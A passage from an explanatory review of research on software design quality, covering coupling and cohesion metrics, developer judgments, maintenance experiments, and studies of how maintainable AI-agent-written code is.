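The original developers largely agreed with the outsiders, giving the top semantic pairs a median rating of 5 in ArgoUML and JHotDraw and 4.5 in jEdit. Only the semantic measure had linked two ArgoUML classes that do similar jobs, and one ArgoUML developer described them as very highly coupled "even if there is no cooperation between them".

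Structural coupling matched the ratings reasonably well in ArgoUML, where its top pairs had a median rating of at least 4. It matched them less well in JHotDraw, where the original developers gave a median rating of 3 to `ZoomTool` and `ZoomUpdateStrategy`, a pair with very low structural coupling. Semantic coupling was also wrong in some cases, such as its score of 0.41 for two JHotDraw classes that developers considered unrelated.

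These results are less solid than one might expect from the number of raters, because only six pairs, two per program, represent the top semantic scores. The 64 outsiders' ratings show how people see those six pairs, but other pairs with high semantic coupling might be rated differently. In addition, 52 of the outsiders were students.

The researchers then tested the measures without raters. They removed the programs' packages (named groups of related classes) and had a tool regroup the classes using each measure. On a scale where 1 means an exact match with the original packages, semantic coupling averaged 0.60, structural coupling 0.53, and logical coupling 0.04. Logical coupling scored so low largely because it had data on so few pairs. The original developers may have grouped classes for reasons other than coupling, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a metric measures coupling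 poorly.

The words in code seem to matter for judging cohesion as well. Da Silva, Sant'Anna and Chavez surveyed 80 developers from nine countries for *An Empirical Study on How Developers Reason about Module Cohesion* and found that the developers judge cohesion by a class's responsibilities. This is close to the old advice to describe a part's purpose in one sentence. It also fits metrics based on vocabulary better than metrics based on shared fields, such as LCOM. Bavota and colleagues describe a smaller study in which 24 IT professionals rated the cohesion of ten classes. The ratings correlated with comment density but not with class size.

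In *Do We Need Improved Code Quality Metrics?*, Sharma and Spinellis (2020) tested LCOM more directly. They wrote eight tiny classes and asked 13 experienced developers whether each was cohesive.

| What most developers said | Number of classes | LCOM by the 1994 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesive | 4 | 0, 1, 1 and 1 |
| Partially cohesive | 1 | 1 |
| Not cohesive | 1 | 3 |
| Impossible to tell | 2 | 0 and 0 |

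The formula identifies the class that plainly lacks cohesion, but it gives the same score to a partially cohesive class and three cohesive ones. It leaves out several connections that developers notice, such as one method calling another or two methods using a field from a parent class. The last two classes have no fields to share, so their perfect scores are meaningless. Such scores are common. Among 90,029 classes and interfaces from 261 Java projects, 17% were interfaces (which only list methods for other classes to supply) or had no methods, and all existing versions of LCOM rated them as perfectly cohesive.

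Sharma and Spinellis propose a replacement, YALCOM ("Yet Another Lack of Cohesion in Methods"), which matches the developers' verdicts on all eight classes. But they designed it to fix the failures they had found in those same classes, so the agreement isn't an independent test.

### Checking metrics against deliberate improvements

Commits offer evidence beyond survey ratings because they show what developers do when they think a design needs work. In *Improving Code*, Pantiuchina, Lanza and Bavota (2018) searched more than 300 million commits on the code-hosting site GitHub for messages that mentioned cohesion, coupling, complexity or readability. After filtering and reading the results, they kept 1,282 commits to Java projects in which developers said they were improving one of these qualities. Of these, 81 concerned cohesion and 493 coupling.

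The researchers computed metrics before and after each commit. Besides CBO and a version of LCOM, they used C3, which measures cohesion by the similarity of the words in a class's methods, and Response for a Class (RFC), which they defined as the number of different methods a class calls.

| What the developer meant to improve | Metric | Share of modified classes whose score improved |
|---|---|---|
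| Cohesion | LCOM | 26% |
| Cohesion | C3 | 40% |
| Coupling | CBO | 16% |
| Coupling | RFC | 22% |

These percentages make the metrics look somewhat worse than they are. A commit in the study could change up to five Java files. If a developer untangles one class and makes small matching edits in four others, only one of the five would be expected to score better. The classes that did not improve also include both those whose scores stayed the same and those whose scores got worse.

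Individual commits give clearer evidence. In one where the metric matched the developer's judgment, moving a separate job out of the `StateGenerator` class lowered its LCOM from 0.83 to 0.69. In another, a developer gathered closely related methods into the `TaskLoader` class to make it more cohesive, but its LCOM rose by 89% because the new methods didn't use the same fields as the old ones. C3 also got worse, apparently because the class had no comments to compare.

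A third developer wanted to separate two parts of a phone app. Instead of creating an object directly, one class now called a method that returned it. The dependency remained, but the class no longer contained the code for building the object, so future changes to that code were less likely to affect it. On average, CBO rose by 16% and RFC by 54% across the three classes involved. Pantiuchina and colleagues found that in most disagreements about coupling, as in this one, the developer wanted to limit the effects of future changes, which doesn't always reduce the current number of dependencies.

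LCOM and CBO did change more favourably in these commits than in 300 randomly chosen ones. The differences were statistically significant, but small or negligible.

AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a similar study, *Do Design Metrics Capture Developers Perception of Quality?* (2019). They used two tools to find commits that contained refactoring in 3,795 well-run Java projects, and kept 1,245 whose messages stated an aim such as better cohesion. They measured only the files involved in the refactoring, which leaves out many incidental edits.

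| Aim | Metric | Median before | Median after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | LCOM | 28.12 | 25.86 | 0.035 |
| Coupling | CBO | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.040 |
| Coupling | Fan-out (outside parts that the code depends on) | 2.75 | 2.68 | 0.046 |
| Coupling | Fan-in (outside parts that depend on the code) | 5.94 | 5.91 | 0.234 |

RFC rose slightly, contrary to the developers' aim, but the rise was not significant. AlOmar and colleagues concluded that LCOM, CBO and fan-out reflect what developers intend. However, none of these results meets the significance threshold of 0.005 that they had set. They ran 27 such comparisons, so even at the usual threshold of 0.05 they could expect one or two significant results by chance. The scores mostly moved in the intended direction, but the changes were small and the evidence for them is weak.

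Both studies look at small edits. *Legacy Software Restructuring* (Anquetil and Laval, 2012) examines a large reorganisation of Eclipse, a widely used programming environment. Between versions 2.0.1 and 3.0, its developers restructured it so that people could build other applications on the same platform. Anquetil and Laval assumed that the restructuring had worked, since Eclipse still used the new architecture six years later. If so, cohesion within packages should have risen and coupling between them should have fallen.

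Average cohesion fell from 0.099 to 0.081 instead, partly because of the formula, which divides the number of dependencies inside a package by the square of its number of classes. A package of 10 classes with 20 dependencies scores 20 / 100 = 0.20, while one with 20 classes and 40 dependencies scores 40 / 400 = 0.10, although each class still depends on two others on average. Eclipse doubled in size during the restructuring, from about 3,200 classes to 6,400, so its score would probably have fallen anyway.

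A simpler metric, the number of outside classes on which a package depends, doesn't have this flaw, but it also got worse. Over the two steps of the restructuring, it rose in 127 cases and fell in 38. The next version, which had no stated restructuring aim, was similar, with 119 rises and 53 falls. One could not tell a major redesign from ordinary growth using either metric. But the redesign also added features, which bring new dependencies, and Eclipse is only one program. The study shows that raw scores are a poor guide to a growing system, but it doesn't show that the redesign failed to reduce coupling in the sense its developers cared about.

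### Why the results conflict

One reason is that researchers use the same name for different calculations. SDSU's *CS 696*, a set of lecture notes from San Diego State University, describes LCOM as ill defined in the original paper, then redefined by Chidamber and Kemerer and again by the software engineer Brian Henderson-Sellers. If a class has *m* methods and the average field is used by *u* of them, the Henderson-Sellers version is:

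LCOM = (*m* − *u*) / (*m* − 1)

`OrderDesk` has four methods, and two of them use each field, so it scores (4 − 2) / (4 − 1) = 0.67. The versions give different results when the programmer adds `reset`. The table leaves out set-up code.

| Version of LCOM | `OrderDesk` | `OrderDesk` with `reset` | `Order` or `Mailer` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of method pairs that share no field | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1994 formula | 2 | 0 | 0 |
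| Number of separate groups of connected methods (best score 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Henderson-Sellers | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| YALCOM | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

All five versions give the split a better score. Adding `reset` gives `OrderDesk` a perfect score under three of them, improves its score a little under another, and leaves it unchanged under the last. A researcher's choice of version could therefore decide whether adding `reset` counts as an improvement.

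Definitions of CBO vary too. Sharma and Spinellis point out that the original definition is unclear about whether to count the classes that depend on a class as well as those it depends on. Pantiuchina and colleagues count only the classes it depends on, while AlOmar and colleagues say they count both. Counting both should give higher numbers, but the median before the commits was 1.19 in the AlOmar study and about 10 in the Pantiuchina study, so the two teams are unlikely to have measured the same thing.

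*Exploring Sustainability in Scientific Software through Code Quality & Test Coverage Metrics* (2026) defines CBO as the number of calls to other modules. By that definition, `checkout` scores 4 in both versions of the shop program, excluding calls that create objects. If CBO counted classes instead, `checkout` would score 1 in version A and 2 in version B.

RFC has the same problem. AlOmar and colleagues used Understand, a commercial tool. A page of its documentation, SciTools' *Chidamber & Kemerer*, matches RFC to a count of the methods a class has. Pantiuchina and colleagues counted the methods a class calls. Moving a method to a parent class can raise the first count without adding any calls, because more classes then inherit the method.

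Class size also distorts the scores. Suppose a class consists of two unrelated halves, each with one field and *n* methods that all use it. The 1994 formula gives the class a score of *n*, while the Henderson-Sellers score falls as *n* rises.

| Methods in each half | 1994 formula | Henderson-Sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (like `OrderDesk`) | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.53 |

In each row, one version makes a class look worse as it grows, and the other makes it look better. Because of this flaw, a study that compares classes of different sizes partly measures size, unless the researchers correct for it.

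The same score can have different causes, which reviewers can take into account but the formulas don't include. The highest LCOM that Sharma and Spinellis found was over 20 million, for a class named `PlanProto` whose nested classes contain 6,893 methods in total. Its name suggests that a tool generated it, in which case nobody needs to edit it by hand and the score hardly matters. Similarly, a class that coordinates many others will have a high CBO even if coordinating them is its proper job.

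Perhaps the most important difference is between ranking extremes and detecting improvement. Bavota and colleagues chose the highest and lowest scores from thousands of pairs, so even a rough measure could put most of them in the right order. Suppose a metric estimates cohesion on a ten-point scale, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points. It would almost never reverse the order of two classes whose true values are 1 and 9. But if a refactoring raises a class from 5 to 6, the metric would show a decline about 36% of the time, assuming the errors before and after are independent. In practice, some errors would cancel out because most of the class stays the same. Pantiuchina and colleagues note that some of their metrics were meant for comparing different pieces of code and may not suit small edits to the same one.

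Disagreement among reviewers also limits how closely a metric can match their judgment. If a single reviewer's ratings have a reliability of 0.4, even a perfect metric would correlate with them at only about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4). But disagreement can't explain the mismatches for `TaskLoader` and `reset`, where the formula leaves out something that matters.

### What metrics are good for

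Metrics are quick to compute and repeatable. Maintainers of a project with 500 open pull requests could compute CBO for all of them in less time than it takes to read one, then use the scores to find unusual cases. *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (2026) uses coupling in this way for class diagrams, which are drawings of a program's classes and the links between them. It adds up six counts of incoming and outgoing dependencies for each class and picks out the classes with much higher totals than the rest. People then check those classes against the requirements and established design principles. Because people make the judgment, a misleadingly high score only wastes some of a reviewer's time. The greater danger is that a bad design, such as `OrderDesk` with `reset`, would get an ordinary score and nobody would be prompted to examine it.

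In a survey of 78 people by Sharma and Spinellis, 52% agreed that existing metrics give them the insight they need into a program's design. But only about a quarter regularly used the coupling metric CBO, and fewer than a fifth used the cohesion metric LCOM. About a third said they often saw wrong values because a tool had implemented a metric incorrectly, so a score can be repeatable and still be wrong.

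Statistical evidence also suggests that the metrics measure something consistent. *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (2026) used factor analysis, which looks for groups of measurements that rise and fall together. Of 34 metrics, 24 fell into six groups: size, cohesion, incoming coupling, outgoing coupling and two aspects of inheritance. The other ten matched no known dimension of quality. The study concludes that its results strongly support the 24 metrics. The results suggest that the cohesion metrics have something in common, but factor analysis can't establish that it is what reviewers mean by cohesion. The results also give a reason to avoid versions of CBO that add incoming and outgoing dependencies together, since the two behave differently.

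Hitz (1996), in *Chidamber and Kemerer's metrics suite*, raised a more basic objection to CBO. In measurement theory, a number measures a property only if people can first rank things by that property, such as by saying which of two classes is more strongly coupled, and the numbers preserve that ranking. Hitz argued that CBO is flawed because nobody had established such a ranking. For example, CBO is 1 for a class that calls one other class fifty times and 2 for a class that calls two others once each, but many developers would call the first more strongly coupled.

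Later reviews have not settled the matter. Champion, Khatri and Hill (2021), in *Qualities of Quality*, examined 75 reviews of research on software quality. One questioned the theoretical basis of both LCOM and CBO, although 24 of the 25 empirical studies it covered had used them. Another found that the best metric depends on the aspect of quality being assessed. Champion and colleagues also note that much of the research uses Java, often the same few programs, including Eclipse and JHotDraw. The evidence may not apply to languages such as Python and JavaScript, where a program can consist largely of functions outside any class.

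Researchers have also tested whether these metrics predict faults, beginning with Basili, Briand and Melo's *A Validation of Object-Oriented Design Metrics as Quality Indicators* (1995). A metric could predict faults even if it didn't match any expert's judgment of good design.

### Scoring AI-written designs

Despite these doubts, researchers use metrics to compare AI-written code with human code, partly because they can measure far more code than experts could read. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C, each pairing a human-written function with AI versions generated from its description. The AI functions had roughly half as many lines and half as many branches. Complexity metrics added little information once the researchers controlled for size, so the AI code scored as simpler largely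 because it was shorter. A shorter function may be better designed, or it may leave out cases that the human author had learned to handle.

Single functions show little about how a program is divided into parts. In *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?*, Zhang, Wen and Tempero (2026) therefore compared whole programs, using a postgraduate assignment to write the board game Kalah in Java. They had 93 student submissions from 2021, before AI coding tools were widely available, and 57 from 2024. They also had three recent models each write the game about 90 times for each of three prompts, and kept only programs that passed all 19 tests.

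Even with the most detailed design advice, the AI programs generally had fewer classes and lower total coupling than the students' programs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to oversimplification. They listed six concepts from the game's rules that could each be a class: board, game, player, pit, house and store. The median student submission had classes for five of them in 2021 and four in 2024, while the AI medians were two or three, depending on the model. An AI program could have low total coupling because it put several jobs into one class, as `OrderDesk` does.

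This interpretation is plausible, but no experts rated the programs. Houses and stores are both kinds of pit, so a good programmer might use one class for all three. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not match developers' perceptions of quality, so they use several together. But some of the measures are related. A program with fewer classes has fewer opportunities for coupling, so agreement between the class count and total coupling adds little evidence.

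The clearest warning comes from the results of one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the three prompts. One gave no design advice, one asked in general terms for a clear object-oriented design, and one gave specific advice about dividing the program into classes with single responsibilities. The table shows median scores. LCOM here is the average share of methods that don't use a given field, and code smells are those that automatic tools detected.

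| Design advice | Classes | Total CBO | Average CBO per class | LCOM of least cohesive class | Code smells per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 425 |
| General | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0.25 | 320 |
| Specific | 4 | 12 | 3 | 0.42 | 207 |

Without design advice, the model typically put the entire game into one class, which gave it the lowest total coupling (CBO) and a perfect cohesion score (LCOM). As the advice became more specific, both scores got worse, while average coupling and the number of code smells fell. Anyone choosing a prompt by either score would have picked the one with no design advice.

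## Whether judgments and metrics predict the cost of later changes

Expert judgment and metrics are both ways to assess a design before anyone has changed it. A more direct test is to make changes and record how long they take and what breaks. Parnas compared two designs in 1972, but only by working out which parts someone would have to edit to make each change. Researchers have since paid developers to make real changes, given AI agents similar work, and tracked code after projects merged it.

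### Four versions of one system

In 2003, Simula Research Laboratory in Norway hired four consultancies to separately build a web application for keeping records of its studies, all from the same specification. The four versions did nearly the same things but had very different designs. In 2008, Simula replaced the platform they ran on and paid two companies in Eastern Europe €50,000 to update them. *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability* (Yamashita and Counsell, 2012) compared the outcome of the updates with assessments of the four systems.

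Six developers each made three changes to one system: connecting it to a new data source, replacing the login, and adding reports that users could customise. Each then made the same changes to a second system. The second attempt took about half as long on average, because the developers had learned the tasks and could reuse code. Yamashita and Counsell therefore counted only the first attempts, which left six observations.

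| | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,205 | 26,662 | 5,768 | 9,942 |
| Code smells that tools detected | 111 | 161 | 44 | 97 |
| Smells per 100 lines | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Rank from each of two experts (1 = easiest to maintain) | 1, 1 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Hours of work, per developer | 57, 110 | 131 | 64, 54 | 63 |
| Defects introduced (weighted), per developer | 18, 12 | 21 | 12, 7 | 10 |

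C needed the least work on average, closely followed by D, then A and finally B. Ranking the systems by their number of smells gives the same order, whereas both experts had expected A to be the easiest to maintain. Yamashita and Counsell also sorted the systems into high, medium and low maintainability. The smell count put three of the four in the right group. The experts' combined view put two in the right group, as did an assessment based on Chidamber and Kemerer's metrics. The paper reports these shares, 0.75 and 0.50, as kappa values, but kappa should correct for chance. With that correction, it would be about 0.64 for the smell count, 0.27 for the metrics and 0.20 for the experts.

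Six observations are too few to show which method is best. The two developers who worked on A took 57 and 110 hours, and the faster one finished sooner than D's only developer. Assigning people to systems differently could have changed the order of the systems.

Much of the smell count's success also comes from size. Seven of the 12 types of smell were significantly more common in larger classes, and a simple count of lines gives the same best and worst systems. But dividing the number of smells by the number of lines would make B, the hardest system to maintain, look like the easiest, because it had the most smells but so many lines that its smell density was the lowest. Among the other three systems, which are closer in size, density correctly ranks A as the worst.

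Other experiments on code smells give mixed results. In one described by Yamashita and Counsell, 24 students and professionals answered questions about code. A God Class (a class that does too much) made no measurable difference on its own, but people took longer and made more mistakes when the code also contained an oversized method.

### What the experts foresaw and what they missed

The experts' written assessments fit the results better than their rankings did, because the assessments took into account the kind of changes to be made. The experts wrote that C might be easy to change in small ways but could not realistically be extended much, and that D could be a good choice for a large extension. Simula's project consisted of small and medium changes, so C's good result fits their assessment. Nobody tested the systems with a large extension. One expert gave more weight to size and simplicity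 and the other to principles of object-oriented design, so they disagreed about whether B or C was worse.

The experts were wrong about A, and interviews with the developers suggest why. In *Do code smells reflect important maintainability aspects?*, Yamashita and Moonen found that all six developers talked about consistency, which the experts had not assessed. In A, classes meant only to read and write data also did other jobs, so developers made false assumptions about what their changes would affect. In D, they could apply the same kind of change to similar classes, and one developer said there were "no surprises".

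The experts also didn't mention existing defects, which developers had to fix in C before they could finish their tasks. These problems are easier to notice while working on a system than while reading it, especially if the reader has little time.

Smell detectors would have missed some of the same problems and several others. A class in A was called `StudySortBean`, although its job was to link studies to employees. In another case, widely used code assumed that every identifier was a whole number, which did no harm until the move to a new platform that used text. An expert could have spotted the assumption in advance, but only by thinking of that particular change.

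### Giving the same task to an AI agent twice

Paying people to maintain several versions of a program is expensive, so Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used AI agents as the maintainers. Their framework, CodeThread, turns a task from a benchmark such as SWE-bench into two steps, so that an agent can build on either human or AI code:

1. The researchers delete the contents of certain functions in a real project but keep each function's name and inputs.
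2. A language model writes a description of the missing code, and an agent uses it to restore the functions. The original code serves as the human version.
3. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests of existing behaviour and still fails the tests for the issue that comes next.
4. The agent then tries to resolve that issue twice, starting once from the human version and once from the agent version. The benchmark's own tests decide whether each attempt succeeds.

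Patel and colleagues drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and tested four models. They report results for between 519 and 754 tasks per model, partly because they limited some runs to save money. To compare the models fairly, they used the 406 tasks that all four had in common. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when an agent built on agent code instead of human code.

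| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The success rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in one. The average fall across all 406 tasks and four models was about 5.5 points. It was larger for refactoring (8.2 points) than for bug fixes (4.1). The biggest fall, 13.1 points, was on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks involve longer edits across several files. Some of the other figures are weak evidence. For example, FeatBench contributed only 16 tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points there came from a single task.

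Agents can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by luck, and the researchers ran each condition only once. In 454 cases in their full results, the agent completed a task on either the human code or the agent code, but not both. Luck alone should have split these cases about evenly, but the agent succeeded on the human code in 292 of them. The disadvantage of agent code is therefore probably real, at least for these models, which newer ones have since replaced.

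### Why agent code was harder to build on

To look for causes, Patel and colleagues used logistic regression on the 405 of these cases with complete data to predict which attempt had succeeded. Four common measures of the inherited code's complexity and length did not help. The regression also included a yes/no label for whether the agent's version checked its inputs or handled errors differently from the human version. This label did help predict success (odds ratio 1.83, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

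An odds ratio of 1.83 means that such a difference multiplies the odds by 1.83. If the attempt on human code would otherwise be the successful one in 60% of cases (odds of 1.5 to 1), the difference raises that to about 73% (odds of about 2.75 to 1).

In the shop program, suppose the human version of `add_item` reports an error when a price is missing, while the agent's version treats the price as zero. If no test tries a missing price, both versions pass. Later, someone asks for a message that warns customers about missing prices. If a programmer or agent relies on the error to trigger the message, it will never appear in the version that treats the price as zero.

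This explains only a small part of the results. The regression's McFadden R² was 0.069, on a scale where 0 means the predictors add nothing and values close to 1 mean near-perfect prediction. The researchers also had an AI judge examine 262 cases in which the agent's functions differed meaningfully from the human ones, and the attempt on the human code succeeded while the attempt on the agent's code failed. The judge traced the failed test to the earlier difference in 54 cases, about one in five.

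The labels for input and error handling also came from an AI judge, but they seem fairly reliable. A person checked 50 of them and confirmed 48, and labels from a different AI judge gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

A change in error handling is a difference in behaviour that the earlier tests missed, not a difference in how the program is divided into parts. CodeThread provides little evidence about that division because it fixes every function's name and inputs, and even gives the agent suggested steps for writing it. The agent never has to decide whether to build one `OrderDesk` or a separate `Order` and `Mailer`. These constraints may also be why complexity predicted nothing, since two versions of a function written to the same outline may not differ much. The estimates are also imprecise. The odds ratio for one complexity measure was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.61,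 so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. The measures did not include coupling or cohesion.

The comparison may also favour human code. The project's developers wrote the later tests for a program that contained the human functions, so the tests may depend on details of how those functions behave. Step 3 could also exclude some of the agents' better work, because it removes any agent version that already resolves the next issue.

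CodeThread compares human code with agent code, but the maintainer is always an agent. Patel and colleagues didn't test people building on agent code because that would require many developers, so their results don't show whether people would have the same difficulty.

### Agents extending their own designs

SlopCodeBench gives agents much more control over the design. Its latest version has 36 problems divided into a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an agent receives new requirements and its own earlier code, but no record of its earlier conversation. The requirements describe only what the program should do, and the agent never sees the tests.

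Orlanski and colleagues measure the resulting code in two ways. The first is erosion, which uses cyclomatic complexity, roughly one plus the number of decisions in a function, such as `if` statements and loops. Each function gets a "mass":

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 16 and eight 25-line functions with a complexity of 2 each. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160 and the small ones have 2 × 5 = 10 each, so erosion is 160 / 240 = 0.67. If a programmer splits the large function into four 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each, erosion falls to 0, whether or not the split makes sense. Both versions of the shop program also score 0, because none of their functions contains more than a simple loop. Erosion can reveal a tangled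 function, but not a class like `OrderDesk` that does two unrelated jobs in short methods.

The other measure is verbosity:

verbosity = lines that are duplicated or match a wasteful pattern / all lines

The researchers wrote 137 rules to find wasteful patterns, such as variables that the program uses only once. A line that is both duplicated and wasteful counts once.

None of the 15 models tested passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all tests, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts at a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one program, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 as the agent copied the same code for seven options.

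To see whether human code behaves similarly, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

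The gap in average scores is large, but the difference in speed is harder to interpret because a step for an agent is a checkpoint that adds a whole feature, while a step for a human project is the gap between two randomly sampled commits. The researchers also based the rules for wasteful patterns partly on habits they had seen in agents, so the rules may catch agents' habits more often than people's. A high score can also reflect a deliberate design choice. Transformers, a popular machine-learning library, has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

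Orlanski and colleagues then tested whether instructions could help. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and another told the agent to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| | Avoid bad habits | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | Basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
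| | Avoid bad habits | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | Basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| | Avoid bad habits | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

Both prompts improved the scores from the start, but the code usually kept getting worse at about the same rate. GPT 5.4 under the first prompt was an exception. The prompts also raised costs by 12% on average, and the agents passed fewer checkpoints in five of the six comparisons. If lower erosion made programs easier to extend, one might expect the agents to pass more checkpoints, especially later ones. Some of the drop in checkpoints passed may have come from the prompts themselves, since the list of bad habits includes unusual error checks and the hidden tests cover error handling.

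### Whether erosion predicts the next change

Orlanski and colleagues checked their scores against later results by calculating how strongly several measures of the code at one checkpoint correlated with the agent's test results and costs at the next. They did not compare the scores with expert ratings.

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
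|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion was almost unrelated to whether the agent succeeded at the next checkpoint and only weakly related to cost. The number of lines of code predicted both better, as it nearly did in the Simula study. Based on the squared correlations, lines of code accounted for about 25% of the variation in cost, and erosion accounted for about 3%.

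Erosion could still be harmful despite these figures. They combine problems of very different difficulty, which could hide a real effect, and damage may take more than one checkpoint to appear. The link with size is also uncertain, because later checkpoints have more code and may also have harder requirements. A better test would compare different agents' programs at the same checkpoint of the same problem. The evidence so far shows that agents produce code with high erosion scores, but not that this erosion makes the next change harder.

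Agents also do worse on other benchmarks when they have to build on their earlier code. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* had agents work through 963 pull requests in order across six Python projects. Giving agents a clean copy of the project for each task overstated their success by up to 20 percentage points. However, this gap includes the effects of ordinary bugs carried over from earlier tasks as well as those of poor design. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) also makes agents build on their own code. It scores every step even if an earlier one failed, but later steps still inherit the faulty code.

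### What happens to agent code after merging

Researchers can measure outcomes in real projects without setting up an experiment. They can follow each line from a merged pull request and record when someone changes or deletes it. They often report a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent-written and human-written lines are to be changed at any moment. A ratio above 1 means agent-written lines tend to be changed sooner.

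Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed agent-written and human-written code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Within projects, there was no clear overall difference in the rate at which agent and human code was changed (hazard ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). Agent code had a higher rate of corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes (hazard ratio 1.49, confidence interval 1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

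Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and reached a conclusion more favourable to agents. No agent's code needed more follow-up commits per changed line than human code. Claude Code had the lowest median, 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for human code. But its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans. One follow-up commit on each would give rates of 0.2 and 1.9 per 100 lines, so most of the gap could come from size alone.

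Kraishan also found that projects later reverted (undid) some agents' changes much more often than others'. The rate was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin, an agent that works with little supervision. Codex may write more reliable code, or people may give it easier tasks.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such findings depend on the researchers' methods. They analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, changing choices such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code in almost all of these analyses, though how much longer varied.

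Whether Devin's code appeared to be changed sooner depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses showed it being changed sooner when every line was treated as independent. Only three did after allowing for lines in the same project being related, and randomly shuffled labels produced about as many. No analysis within projects showed a difference. Lines are rarely independent, because one commit can rewrite a thousand of them, and counting that as a thousand separate events makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

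Small choices about the data can also change the results. In the team's earlier study, the share of human-written lines that were later changed rose from 30% to 50% when the data included third-party code that developers had copied into their projects. In another analysis, a search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" label that agents add to their commits, so agent code appeared to receive far more preventive maintenance than human code.

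Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data. They too found no overall difference within projects, but the result for corrective changes depended on how they classified commits. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (kappa of 0.38), while language models agreed much better (0.69 to 0.72). Xia and Miller combined rules with a language model and report a kappa of 0.94 on 100 commits that one of them labelled. Xia and Miller's finding that agent code needs more bug fixes is therefore plausible but not yet well established.

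Even a perfect measure of how long code survives would be an uncertain guide to its design. Lines may last because they are well designed, as the code in `Mailer` would when the shop adds text messages, or because developers are afraid to change them. The developer who worked on Simula's System B, for example, avoided refactoring it because the risk was too high. Bug fixes are easier to interpret, but they mainly show that the code was wrong, which can also happen in a good design.

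### Cost, delay and other causes

Good evidence from human maintainers is expensive. Simula spent about €156,000 on building the four systems and, five years after the original contracts, another €50,000 on changing them. If developers' times on the same task have a standard deviation of 35% of the average, detecting a 20% difference between two designs with the usual 80% probability would take about 48 developers per design. At Simula's price of roughly €4,200 for each developer and system, that single comparison would cost about €400,000.

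Studies of merged code avoid this expense, but researchers have to wait months to see how the code changes, and by then developers may be using newer models. Researchers also can't control which code is written by agents and which by humans. Xia and Miller found that agent code was changed sooner, relative to human code, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. A rise of ten percentage points in that share went with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. This may be because review catches bad agent code, but projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways, or use agents for riskier work.

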